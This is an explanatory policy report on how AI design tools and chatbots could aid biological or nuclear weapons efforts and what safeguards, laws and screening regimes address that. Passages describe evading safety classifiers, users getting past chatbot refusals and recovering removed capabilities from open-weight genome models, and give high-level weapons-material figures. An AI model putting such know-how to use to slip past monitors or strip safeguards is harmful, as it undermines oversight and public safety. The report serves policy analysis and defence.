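Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs may be impossible to make in practice. He still thinks the risk is serious, because software that looks for resemblance to known threats will have trouble detecting a protein that resembles none of them.

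The repair had to come from the screening vendors, because the design tools were open source and already in circulation.

### Skill, and what agents might do to it

Design tools mostly help people who already have expertise. In the phage project, standard gene-finding programs recognised at most seven of ΦX174's eleven genes, so the researchers had to write their own program to evaluate Evo's designs. They also had to choose a starting virus, set criteria for a good design and discard more than 99.9% of the candidates. A novice with the same model would not know which of its many DNA sequences to try. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thinks these tools carry less risk than ordinary chatbots, because people must test each design in the laboratory and few designs pass.

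That argument is weaker if software can supply the skill. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, says in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* that protein design tools already lower the expertise the work requires. Language model agents, which run other software and act on the results, could lower it further. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, says in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that future agents might guide non-experts through the details of biological design. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the combination of chatbots and open biological tools the most immediate danger, and AI-assisted pathogen design a longer-term danger with worse consequences.

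The evidence for this is limited so far. CRISPR-GPT helped junior researchers edit genes, but they had a laboratory and some training. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, chatbots made no difference to novices on the long virology design problem, though every participant had the key paper. The chatbots dated from 2025, and newer models are much better at running software unsupervised.

AI agents still can't do physical lab work themselves, but automated laboratories might do it for them. Chan and colleagues describe systems for protein engineering in which a model proposes designs, machines build and test them, and the results improve the next round. The Congressional Research Service notes that some automated laboratories can run experiments with little or no human involvement. If such services become cheap, a 5% success rate will be much less of an obstacle, since each failure will use some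 machine time instead of a week of a scientist's work. Laboratory operators would then need to know who their customers are, much as DNA suppliers do.

### Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data

Training a design tool to refuse requests makes little sense, but its developer can choose its training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The Arc Institute says that Evo therefore "cannot generate human viral sequences".

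The published evidence shows that excluding data from training is not, on its own, a dependable safeguard for an open-weight model. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that Evo 2 performed poorly on proteins from human viruses, which shows that leaving such viruses out of its training data affected the model as released. But anyone can download Evo 2 and change it, and Brian Hie, who leads the Stanford group, acknowledges in Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) that bad actors could use modified versions. Black, Hanke and colleagues tested the safeguard in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) and found that a person with a downloaded copy could recover part of the missing ability. They measured this with prediction tasks on a computer and made no virus, so the result is only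 weak evidence of whether such a model could design one that works.

Even without tampering, nobody knows how much protection leaving out the data gives. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas it is unclear whether a model would need flu sequences to recreate the 1918 pandemic strain, or could work it out from other viral genomes. If other genomes are enough, developers would have to leave out far more data, and the tools would become less useful for vaccines and other medicine.

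Hie defends open release, arguing that existing pathogens are easier to obtain and make than AI designs, and that the tools help with defence. He is probably right about an attacker today, who would have little reason to use an untested design. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University consider future risks in a commentary that *Science* published with the phage paper. They warn of new pathogens that existing countermeasures could not contain, and argue that nobody should use these methods to generate genomes for viruses that infect people, animals or plants. They also say that AI can now write viral genomes but that rules for using it safely don't yet exist, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

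Another group, including Bloomfield and Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, proposes controlling the data itself. Their proposal, described in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), would keep most biological data open and restrict access only to a narrow band connecting viral genes to traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion. The National Academies wanted the government to watch similar data. The proposal would be most effective for data from experiments that scientists have yet to run or publish, since older data has already been widely copied.

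### Managed access

A developer can also control who uses the tool through managed access, which means keeping the model on its own servers or giving copies only to people it has checked. When Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 in November 2024, for example, academics had to apply for the trained parameters. The terms also barred commercial use, so safety was not the only motive. Keeping a model on a server gives more protection than vetting people before giving them a copy, because the developer can see what users do and cut them off.

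Few developers do any of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts, says that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguard, though many of those tools pose little danger and may not need one. The 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, is more telling. It assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in its highest category of concern, and 8 of those 13 were fully open. One developer's safeguards achieve little if an attacker can switch to an unguarded tool that is nearly as good.

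## What AI could add to a nuclear weapons effort

A nuclear weapon designer can't order plutonium or highly enriched uranium from a supplier the way a virus designer can order DNA made to a chosen sequence. How much AI could help therefore depends on whether it could help someone get the material, and on how hard the rest of the work is for someone who already has it.

### How much material a weapon takes

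The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

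| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The isotope uranium-235 sustains the chain reaction but makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium typically contains 90% or more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to making uranium for weapons, because the isotopes' chemical and physical properties are so similar that separating them is difficult and expensive.

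Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the significant quantity is an inspection standard, although people often take it for the minimum needed to build a bomb. Moore also explains that the US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the 4-kilogram figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

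In setting its conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state has every facility ready, has tested its processes, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. It therefore already plans for a state that has solved the design problem, so an AI model that helped with design would not change its timetable. A model that helped a state produce nuclear material secretly, or hide its removal from a declared site, would be a much bigger problem for inspectors.

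### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design a "credible nuclear weapon" using only public information. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, has released the parts of the results that the government allows the public to see.

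The two physicists were David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recent doctorates. They could read open literature and get unclassified computing support, but the laboratory made them communicate with their supervisors in writing so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They chose a harder design than they needed to, partly because they found it more interesting.

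The work took about three person-years over three calendar years. In April 1967 the team submitted its design to a hypothetical test. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, later told the team that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

By the 1960s, a few good physicists with a library could produce a design that weapons experts took seriously. A chatbot that found and explained the same literature might have saved them months, but they succeeded without one. A decade later, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, also designed a weapon on paper from public information. *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, recounts that the government classified his work under the Atomic Energy Act.

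The experiment is weaker evidence about less able teams, which Livermore never tested. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because Livermore hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A less able team might need much more help, and a language model could make a difference to it.

No one built the device, either. Dobson and Selden's report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, but Frank thought understanding, like a laboratory biologist's tacit knowledge, was much harder to pass on than blueprints.

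The experiment also left out the hardest part, which is obtaining the plutonium. An appendix to the physicists' report estimated that to produce 50 kilograms, about six significant quantities, the imaginary country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, at a typical cost of $60 million (roughly $600 million today). Running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. If an AI system had cut the design work from three person-years to a few weeks, the country would still have had to pay almost all of these costs.

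### A terrorist group and a state

A terrorist group with no fissile material would first need AI to help it steal or buy some, perhaps by finding weaknesses in a site's computer systems or planning the theft. This help would differ from explaining physics, so tests of a model's weapons knowledge would not measure it.

AI would matter much more to a group that already had enough fissile material, because design and fabrication would then be its main obstacles. Selden said decades after the experiment that a terrorist group could certainly build a weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". A model could supply some of the technical knowledge, but not a workshop or people who can handle the metal safely. Restricting model outputs about weapons is a backup in case physical security fails, so the case for it depends partly on how confident one is that no group will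 ever get the material.

A state with an enrichment programme already has physicists, engineers and a plant that can make the fissile material. It would probably use AI to save time, for example by diagnosing faults in the plant, running simulations or looking for suppliers of parts that other countries won't sell it. Each improvement might be small, but the state could use it immediately. Saving time matters to a government trying to finish a weapon before inspectors or foreign intelligence services find out.

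A state with no enrichment plant is somewhere in between. AI might help its engineers learn faster, but they would still need the equipment, and buying it could reveal the programme. All these assessments are based on how weapons programmes work. No one appears to have published a trial comparing people with and without a language model on any part of a nuclear weapons effort.

### The classifier for nuclear conversations

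The best-documented public work is on detecting dangerous conversations, which is a separate question from how much a model could help. It grew out of tests by the Energy Department's NNSA, which began trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. The agency worked in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

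In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had used what the NNSA learned to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. It is meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on harmful and harmless artificial prompts. The NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process.

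Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company used artificial prompts to protect its users' privacy. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, so these percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, about 80 would have been harmless. Classifying all 80 correctly is a good result, but it is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%.

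That matters because almost everyone who talks to a chatbot about nuclear subjects is harmless. Suppose one in 10,000 such conversations came from someone seeking a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and also flag about 10,000 innocent ones, all of which a person or another system would have to sort through.

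The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, although a real attacker would presumably be less obvious than the testers were.

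None of these figures measures uplift. A classifier could reliably recognise questions about weapons even if the model's answers were useless, and the few conversations it missed could contain very useful answers.

### What developers report about nuclear risk

AI developers publish far less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency gave Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They don't need fissile material, but they would kill far fewer people than nuclear weapons.

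The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 still had a section on radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic reported there that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had also assessed the model before release, including its capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its description of their work gives no nuclear findings.

The February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a heading for all four kinds of weapon, but the summary of the May card for Opus 4.8 mentions only chemical and biological weapons. The July card for Claude Opus 5 has CB-1 and CB-2 as its only weapons thresholds, and no nuclear section. The omission may mean that the company considers nuclear risk low or leaves the subject to the NNSA, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested the newer models and found them safe.

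OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had tested its models only on unclassified nuclear knowledge, and that without access to classified information it could not fully assess whether they would help with weapons. That April it moved nuclear and radiological risk from the main categories of its safety framework to a group for further research. Google's 2025 framework used a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a finding on that threshold does not measure the nuclear risk separately.

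### Secret questions, secret answers

Tests of whether AI models could help with nuclear weapons are harder to publish than similar tests in biology, where researchers can use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one and report the results. A list of good nuclear test questions would show outsiders what the government considers most sensitive. Publishing marked answers would be worse, because confirming that a model's answer was correct could itself reveal weapons information. A company with no access to classified material can't easily write the questions or mark the answers. The public therefore learns little more than that testing took place.

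Sceptics can fairly object that outsiders cannot judge a classifier built on secret criteria. The NNSA wrote the criteria, supplied example prompts and approved the labels, so the 2025 test mainly measured whether the classifier agreed with the NNSA. If the criteria left out a dangerous subject, the test prompts probably did too, and the omission would not have lowered the score. Anthropic also revised the classifier between rounds and has not said whether the final figures came from prompts held out from that work. If they did not, they may overstate the classifier's performance.

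Anthropic says the NNSA had to protect secrets and the company had to protect users' data, and that artificial prompts let them work together without exposing either. Publishing the warning signs would also tell an attacker what to avoid. These are good reasons to keep the list of signs secret, but they don't give the public grounds to trust the classifier's results. People with security clearances who did not build the classifier could test it on fresh prompts and publish the error rates. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill that Deseret News described in August 2026, would require national laboratories to test the largest models for nuclear risks.

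The NNSA could also publish a short statement on whether a given model helped its testers beyond what they could find in a library, without releasing the test questions or answers. There is a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, where almost everything Livermore's physicists told officials was secret except that they had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded.

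## Criminal law, the pathogen list and research oversight

Anyone who starts a biological weapons effort in the United States commits a serious federal crime, regardless of how much AI contributes. Existing law is much less clear about a company whose model helped, and about risky laboratory work that nobody intends as a weapon.

### The biological weapons statute

Section 175 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. Congress passed it in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The section, as printed in govinfo's *Title 18*, also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, so the FBI can make an arrest before anyone has produced anything. It applies abroad when the offender or the victim is American.

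The phrase "for use as a weapon" covers any purpose other than protection, genuine research or another peaceful use. In October 2001 Congress added a lesser offence of possessing an agent of a type, or in a quantity, that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. For that offence a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the person planned a weapon.

Neither offence depends on a list of pathogens. The code defines a biological agent as any microorganism or infectious substance that can cause disease or other harm, including bioengineered and synthesised components. Section 175 therefore covers a new virus designed with AI as clearly as it covers anthrax.

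Section 175b does depend on a list, and an outdated reference to that list led a court to dismiss a charge in Georgia. In February 2017 William Christopher Gibbs drove himself to hospital after trying to make ricin, a poison, and getting some on himself. Prosecutors charged him with possessing it without registration. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) explains that the court dismissed the charge because health officials had moved part of the list, including ricin, to a section of the regulations that the statute didn't mention. They had moved it in 2005, and Congress didn't fix the statute until July 2019.

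### Teaching someone to make a weapon

A separate offence covers instruction in making or using weapons. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone had posted the recipe for a similar bomb online, and Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on such instruction. The eventual law, section 842(p), makes it a crime to teach the making or use of an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, either intending that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence or knowing that the particular person receiving it intends to use it that way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the ban covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and applies to companies as well as individuals.

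Supporters needed three Congresses to pass the ban. Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that many people lawfully teach others to make explosives, and critics doubted that the ban was compatible with free speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg* decision, the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker means to incite it and it is likely to follow imminently. The Congressional Research Service thought later rulings left more room to punish someone who instructs particular people in a specific crime. The law is defensible largely because of its conditions about intent and knowledge, without which it could apply to a virology textbook.

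The planned crime must also count as a "crime of violence". In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), an immigration case, the Supreme Court found half of the usual definition unconstitutionally vague. The other half covers crimes that have force, or the threat of it, as an element. A prosecutor may therefore need evidence that the recipient planned to carry out an attack, not just to possess an agent.

### A developer who does not know

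A man planning an attack could hide his purpose from a chatbot and get useful answers, and the chatbot's developer might first learn of the plot from the news. The man would be guilty of several crimes, but whether the developer was guilty of any would depend mostly on its state of mind.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 175(a) | Making, getting or keeping a biological weapon, or helping a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Knowing, for a purpose that isn't peaceful | Life |
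| Section 175(b) | Possessing an agent that no peaceful purpose justifies | Knowing | 10 years |
| Section 175b | Possessing a select agent without registration | Knowing | 5 years |
| Section 175b | Giving a select agent to someone unregistered | Knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that the person is unregistered | 5 years |
| Section 842(p)(2)(A) | Teaching or distributing weapons information | Intending its use in a crime of violence | 20 years |
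| Section 842(p)(2)(B) | Giving weapons information to a particular person | Knowing that this person intends such a crime | 20 years |

The possession and transfer offences don't apply, because the company never held an agent and a chatbot's answer isn't one. The ban on helping others requires knowledge and covers only help to a foreign state or an organisation, not to a man acting alone. Prosecutors would have to use the general law on aiding and abetting, which, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, requires a deliberate act intended to make the crime succeed. Section 842(p) comes closest because it punishes supplying information, but the company didn't intend a crime or know that this user intended one.

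Developers know in general that people can misuse their models. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that nobody can vet all the training data by hand, that dangerous material ends up in it, and that users find ways past refusals. This general awareness does not meet section 842(p)'s second condition, which concerns a particular recipient's intentions.

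The courts have drawn a similar line in older cases about companies with criminal customers. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Five executives of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, pleaded guilty or were convicted. Their staff had edited the advertisements and coached customers on avoiding detection. A developer that offers every customer the same chatbot, with safeguards, looks more like FedEx, while one that sold an unguarded model to people looking for weapons advice would look more like Backpage.

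*Unsettled Law* (2024) goes further and suggests that developers may "effectively be immune from virtually all criminal liability". That is probably too strong, partly because companies now monitor conversations. If a developer's staff read a user's description of his plan and left his account open, prosecutors could argue that the company knew what he intended. It is less clear whether an automated flag that no employee read would count as the company's knowledge. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them, so a company that switched off its monitoring to stay ignorant would be taking a risk. But these criminal statutes don't require a company to monitor anyone.

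State law sometimes punishes recklessness, which is easier to prove than intent. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but the jury acquitted the company. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI bears responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. Ramsden and Loring (2026) call the investigation one of the first public attempts by a state to explore such liability, and they see the mental element as the main obstacle. Homicide charges also require a death, so they are poorly suited to preventing a pandemic.

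In the Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill*, a criminal law professor argues for changing the mental element by prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind where a chatbot has full information about a highly foreseeable crime and helps anyway. That change would cover a user who says what he plans to do, but not the man in the example, because nothing in his conversation revealed his purpose.

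### How the Select Agent Program works

The Select Agent Program supervises laboratories before any crime occurs. Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. The rule covers universities, companies, government laboratories and sole traders, regardless of who funds the work. The underlying statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 262a*, requires applicants to have a lawful purpose and the government to keep a national database.

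The regulations as of August 2026 (eCFR, *Select Agents and Toxins*) list 44 agents and toxins that threaten people, 13 of which carry extra requirements. The Agriculture Department's regulations cover further threats to animals and crops. A certificate lasts up to three years and covers only the agents and activities it names, at one site. Everyone with access needs the government's approval after a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. The government must refuse anyone whom section 175b bars from possessing select agents, such as fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions. It may also refuse people whom law enforcement or intelligence agencies reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism.

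Each laboratory must write a security plan that covers its computer systems as well as its doors and freezers. It must also name a Responsible Official, who makes sure that someone inspects every registered room once a year. The government can inspect a laboratory before issuing a certificate. If it later suspends or revokes the certificate, the laboratory must stop work on the agent at once. Anyone who knowingly keeps a select agent without registering faces the five-year prison term in section 175b.

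These controls make it hard to steal or secretly buy a dangerous pathogen from a legitimate laboratory. They do less to stop an attacker who makes the agent from synthetic DNA without registering.

### New designs and a list of names

The regulations cover some synthetic material, including synthetic copies of listed viruses. DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus is itself a select agent, as is DNA that can be used to produce a working form of a listed toxin. Genetically modified versions of listed agents are also covered.

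Designs that differ more from the original are harder to classify because the regulations don't specify how many changes turn a modified version of a listed virus into a different virus. Species names don't resolve this either, because definitions of a species differ, as they did for the most unusual of the AI-designed phages. A separate criminal ban on smallpox, section 175c in govinfo's *Title 18*, avoids the problem by covering any derivative that contains more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. But someone had to choose that cut-off, and it works only for a virus that Congress had already identified.

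Toxins raise the same difficulty. An AI-rewritten toxin from Wittmann and colleagues' study might not count as a form of the listed toxin, even if it proved poisonous. One entry on the list tries to cover variants by specifying a pattern of amino acids, with some positions fixed and others free. The entry does not cover a protein that falls outside this pattern but has the same effect in the body.

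Officials can add new agents to the list, but they first have to know that an agent exists and conclude that it poses a severe threat. In November 2021 they added viruses made by deliberately combining parts of the first SARS virus with the one that causes COVID-19. By then the pandemic was almost two years old and scientists understood both viruses well. If someone designs an agent with AI, the designer may be the only person who knows about it. The program also regulates only physical material, so nobody has to register a sequence stored on a computer until someone makes the DNA.

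The gap is therefore in the supervision of legitimate research. Making a new pathogen as a weapon violates section 175 whether or not the pathogen is on the list, but a careless or overambitious researcher who makes one for legitimate reasons may not have to tell the program anything.

### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

Research oversight is meant to catch that researcher, and it operates mainly through federal funding. The 2024 policy covered dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate work that someone could use to cause harm, and work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. It built on policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 required officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy and suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that makes a biological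 agent more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, put the order into effect through notices from May and June 2025, which are listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The order also led to the DNA screening policy of November 2026.

The replacement took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it spread or evade immunity, changing which hosts it infects, or bringing back an extinct one. The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal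 consequences".

A single independent body must review research that might meet the definition and advise the funding agency on whether it does. The policy also bans federal funding for life-sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern in other foreign countries.

Scientists who apply for federal money must declare in writing whether their project falls under the definitions, and their institution must certify the application. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project doesn't qualify. A scientist who does banned research by accident must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and its eligibility for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue for three times its losses when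 someone obtains federal money by deception.

### Work that begins in a computer

The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent resulting from computational work that would meet the policy's definitions. If a federally funded team used an AI model to design a more transmissible human virus and proposed to make it, the ban would cover constructing the virus.

The policy mostly wouldn't cover the design. It states that purely computational research is "not prohibited", even when researchers develop models and software or use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. This is because the policy defines dangerous research as research "with a biological agent", and a computer file isn't one. Training Evo 2, the genome language model behind the phage designs, would therefore fall outside the policy,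 as would using it to generate thousands of viral genomes without building any of them.

One can reasonably argue for drawing the line there, since a file can't infect anyone, most designs don't work, and a ban on computational design would cover much ordinary vaccine and drug research. But a federally funded group could publish a dangerous design, or a model that produces such designs, and someone else with no federal money could do the laboratory work. For now, the policy's response is an interagency group, convened by the White House science office, that will monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

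### Laboratories with private money

Privately financed research is the other large gap. A university that takes federal life-sciences funding must check all of its life-sciences research against the definitions, including projects that a company or foundation pays for, and each year report any that qualify to its main federal funder. But the ban applies only to federal funding. The policy "strongly" encourages universities to stop dangerous work that others finance, but does not require them to.

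A laboratory with no federal funding doesn't even have to report. The U.S. Government policy encourages it to adopt equivalent checks and states that failing to do so may affect its chances of federal funding later. That may persuade a biotechnology start-up that hopes for a grant, but it is unlikely to persuade a wealthy company that doesn't need one. An AI developer that trains a biological model with private money is outside the ban for two reasons, its source of funding and the kind of work it does. A laboratory without federal funding still has to obey the criminal law and, if it holds a listed agent, the select agent rules.

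According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require "additional statutory action". A working group is to consider options for privately funded research.

### The case for broader oversight, and its costs

That footnote is a good part of the case for a statute. Excluding private laboratories makes little sense on safety grounds, since an escaped virus is equally dangerous whoever paid for the research. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) add that governments have spent half a century patching problems as they arose. They say officials rarely evaluated the resulting policies, some of which wouldn't have prevented the incidents that prompted them.

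The bill they support, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026, would give the White House 90 days to assess the whole system and could lead to a central oversight office. The Congressional Research Service mentions another Senate bill, S. 4363, under which the next biodefence threat assessment could examine engineered biology and how to modernise the rules. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends unless it passes them.

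Many scientists think the new policy already goes too far. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts said that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The list of seven outcomes can cover useful research. Finding out which mutations let a virus escape a vaccine can mean making such a virus, but the results can help developers update the vaccine. The policy doesn't prohibit developing essential medical countermeasures, and it allows a 30-day review in emergencies, but those provisions are less useful for basic research whose medical value nobody can yet demonstrate.

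The text also supports the complaint that the definitions are vague. Read literally, a "biological agent" includes a phage, because a phage kills bacteria, which are living organisms. The Stanford team's phages overcame resistant *E. coli*, which looks a lot like changing what a virus can infect. Such work falls outside the ban only because of the requirement of "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as an event with "a substantially negative outcome" for public health, the economy or certain other interests. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", although whether work is banned or needs a review depends on that term.

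Some of this vagueness comes from giving up a list. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the policy as a move from a limited set of regulated pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. Consequences are a better test for an organism that has never existed, but scientists have to guess at them, whereas they could look up a pathogen's name on a list. With five years of funding at stake, many will guess cautiously and drop projects that the review body would have approved.

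Guidance from the funding agencies could settle some of the doubtful cases. The policy required the agencies to issue this guidance to research institutions within 120 days, by 17 November 2026, and gave the institutions until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance is out and the reviews are running.

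## How orders for synthetic DNA are screened

The select agent rules protect samples in registered laboratories, but some viruses and toxins can be made using custom DNA ordered from a supplier. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private groups then took the first steps to prevent misuse, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Many of the major suppliers now screen orders voluntarily. The White House policy of 5 November 2026 will make screening mandatory for part of the market.

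### One order from start to finish

Suppose a university biologist wants a bacterial gene about 1,000 letters long. She pastes the sequence into a supplier's website. Before making the DNA, the supplier checks both her and the sequence.

The customer check resembles the "know your customer" rules in banking. The supplier confirms the customer's identity and checks that they work at a real institution with a plausible use for the gene. This is good at catching invented laboratories but much weaker against an insider, whose name, employer and delivery address are all genuine.

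Software then compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it resembles a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA that helps make a pathogen or toxin dangerous, the software flags the order for an employee to review. Gammack, who runs a synthesis company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier then investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

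The reviewer needs the results of both checks because a gene from a dangerous virus may be an ordinary purchase for a vaccine laboratory but alarming if the customer has no laboratory. If the biologist's gene is also found in harmless bacteria, the reviewer releases the order, perhaps a day or two late. If her explanation doesn't fit the sequence, the supplier can refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

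The supplier also keeps a record of the order and of what the customer said about it. Investigators could later use these records to trace who bought the DNA behind an outbreak, though the records don't stop anyone at the time of the order.

### False alarms and short sequences

Most false alarms happen because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, including genes for routine tasks that every cell performs. A match may therefore show only that two organisms have a common ancestor. To allow for this, the 2024 federal framework let suppliers exempt sequences that technically counted as being of concern but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

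Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, says in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands Gets Harder* that genes keep getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Software can do most of the screening, but each near-match takes up a highly paid employee's time, so false alarms cost money. Gammack adds that screening delays some orders and sometimes forces a company to turn customers away, and that a competitor that doesn't screen may win the sale.

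Short sequences are harder to screen because a short stretch of a dangerous gene is more likely to also appear in a harmless one. Any screening rule therefore has to set a minimum length. The new federal policy sets it at 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA. There are about 10^30 possible sequences of that length, so two unrelated organisms would almost never share one by chance, though related organisms often do. A lower minimum would cover more orders but also send more harmless ones to human reviewers.

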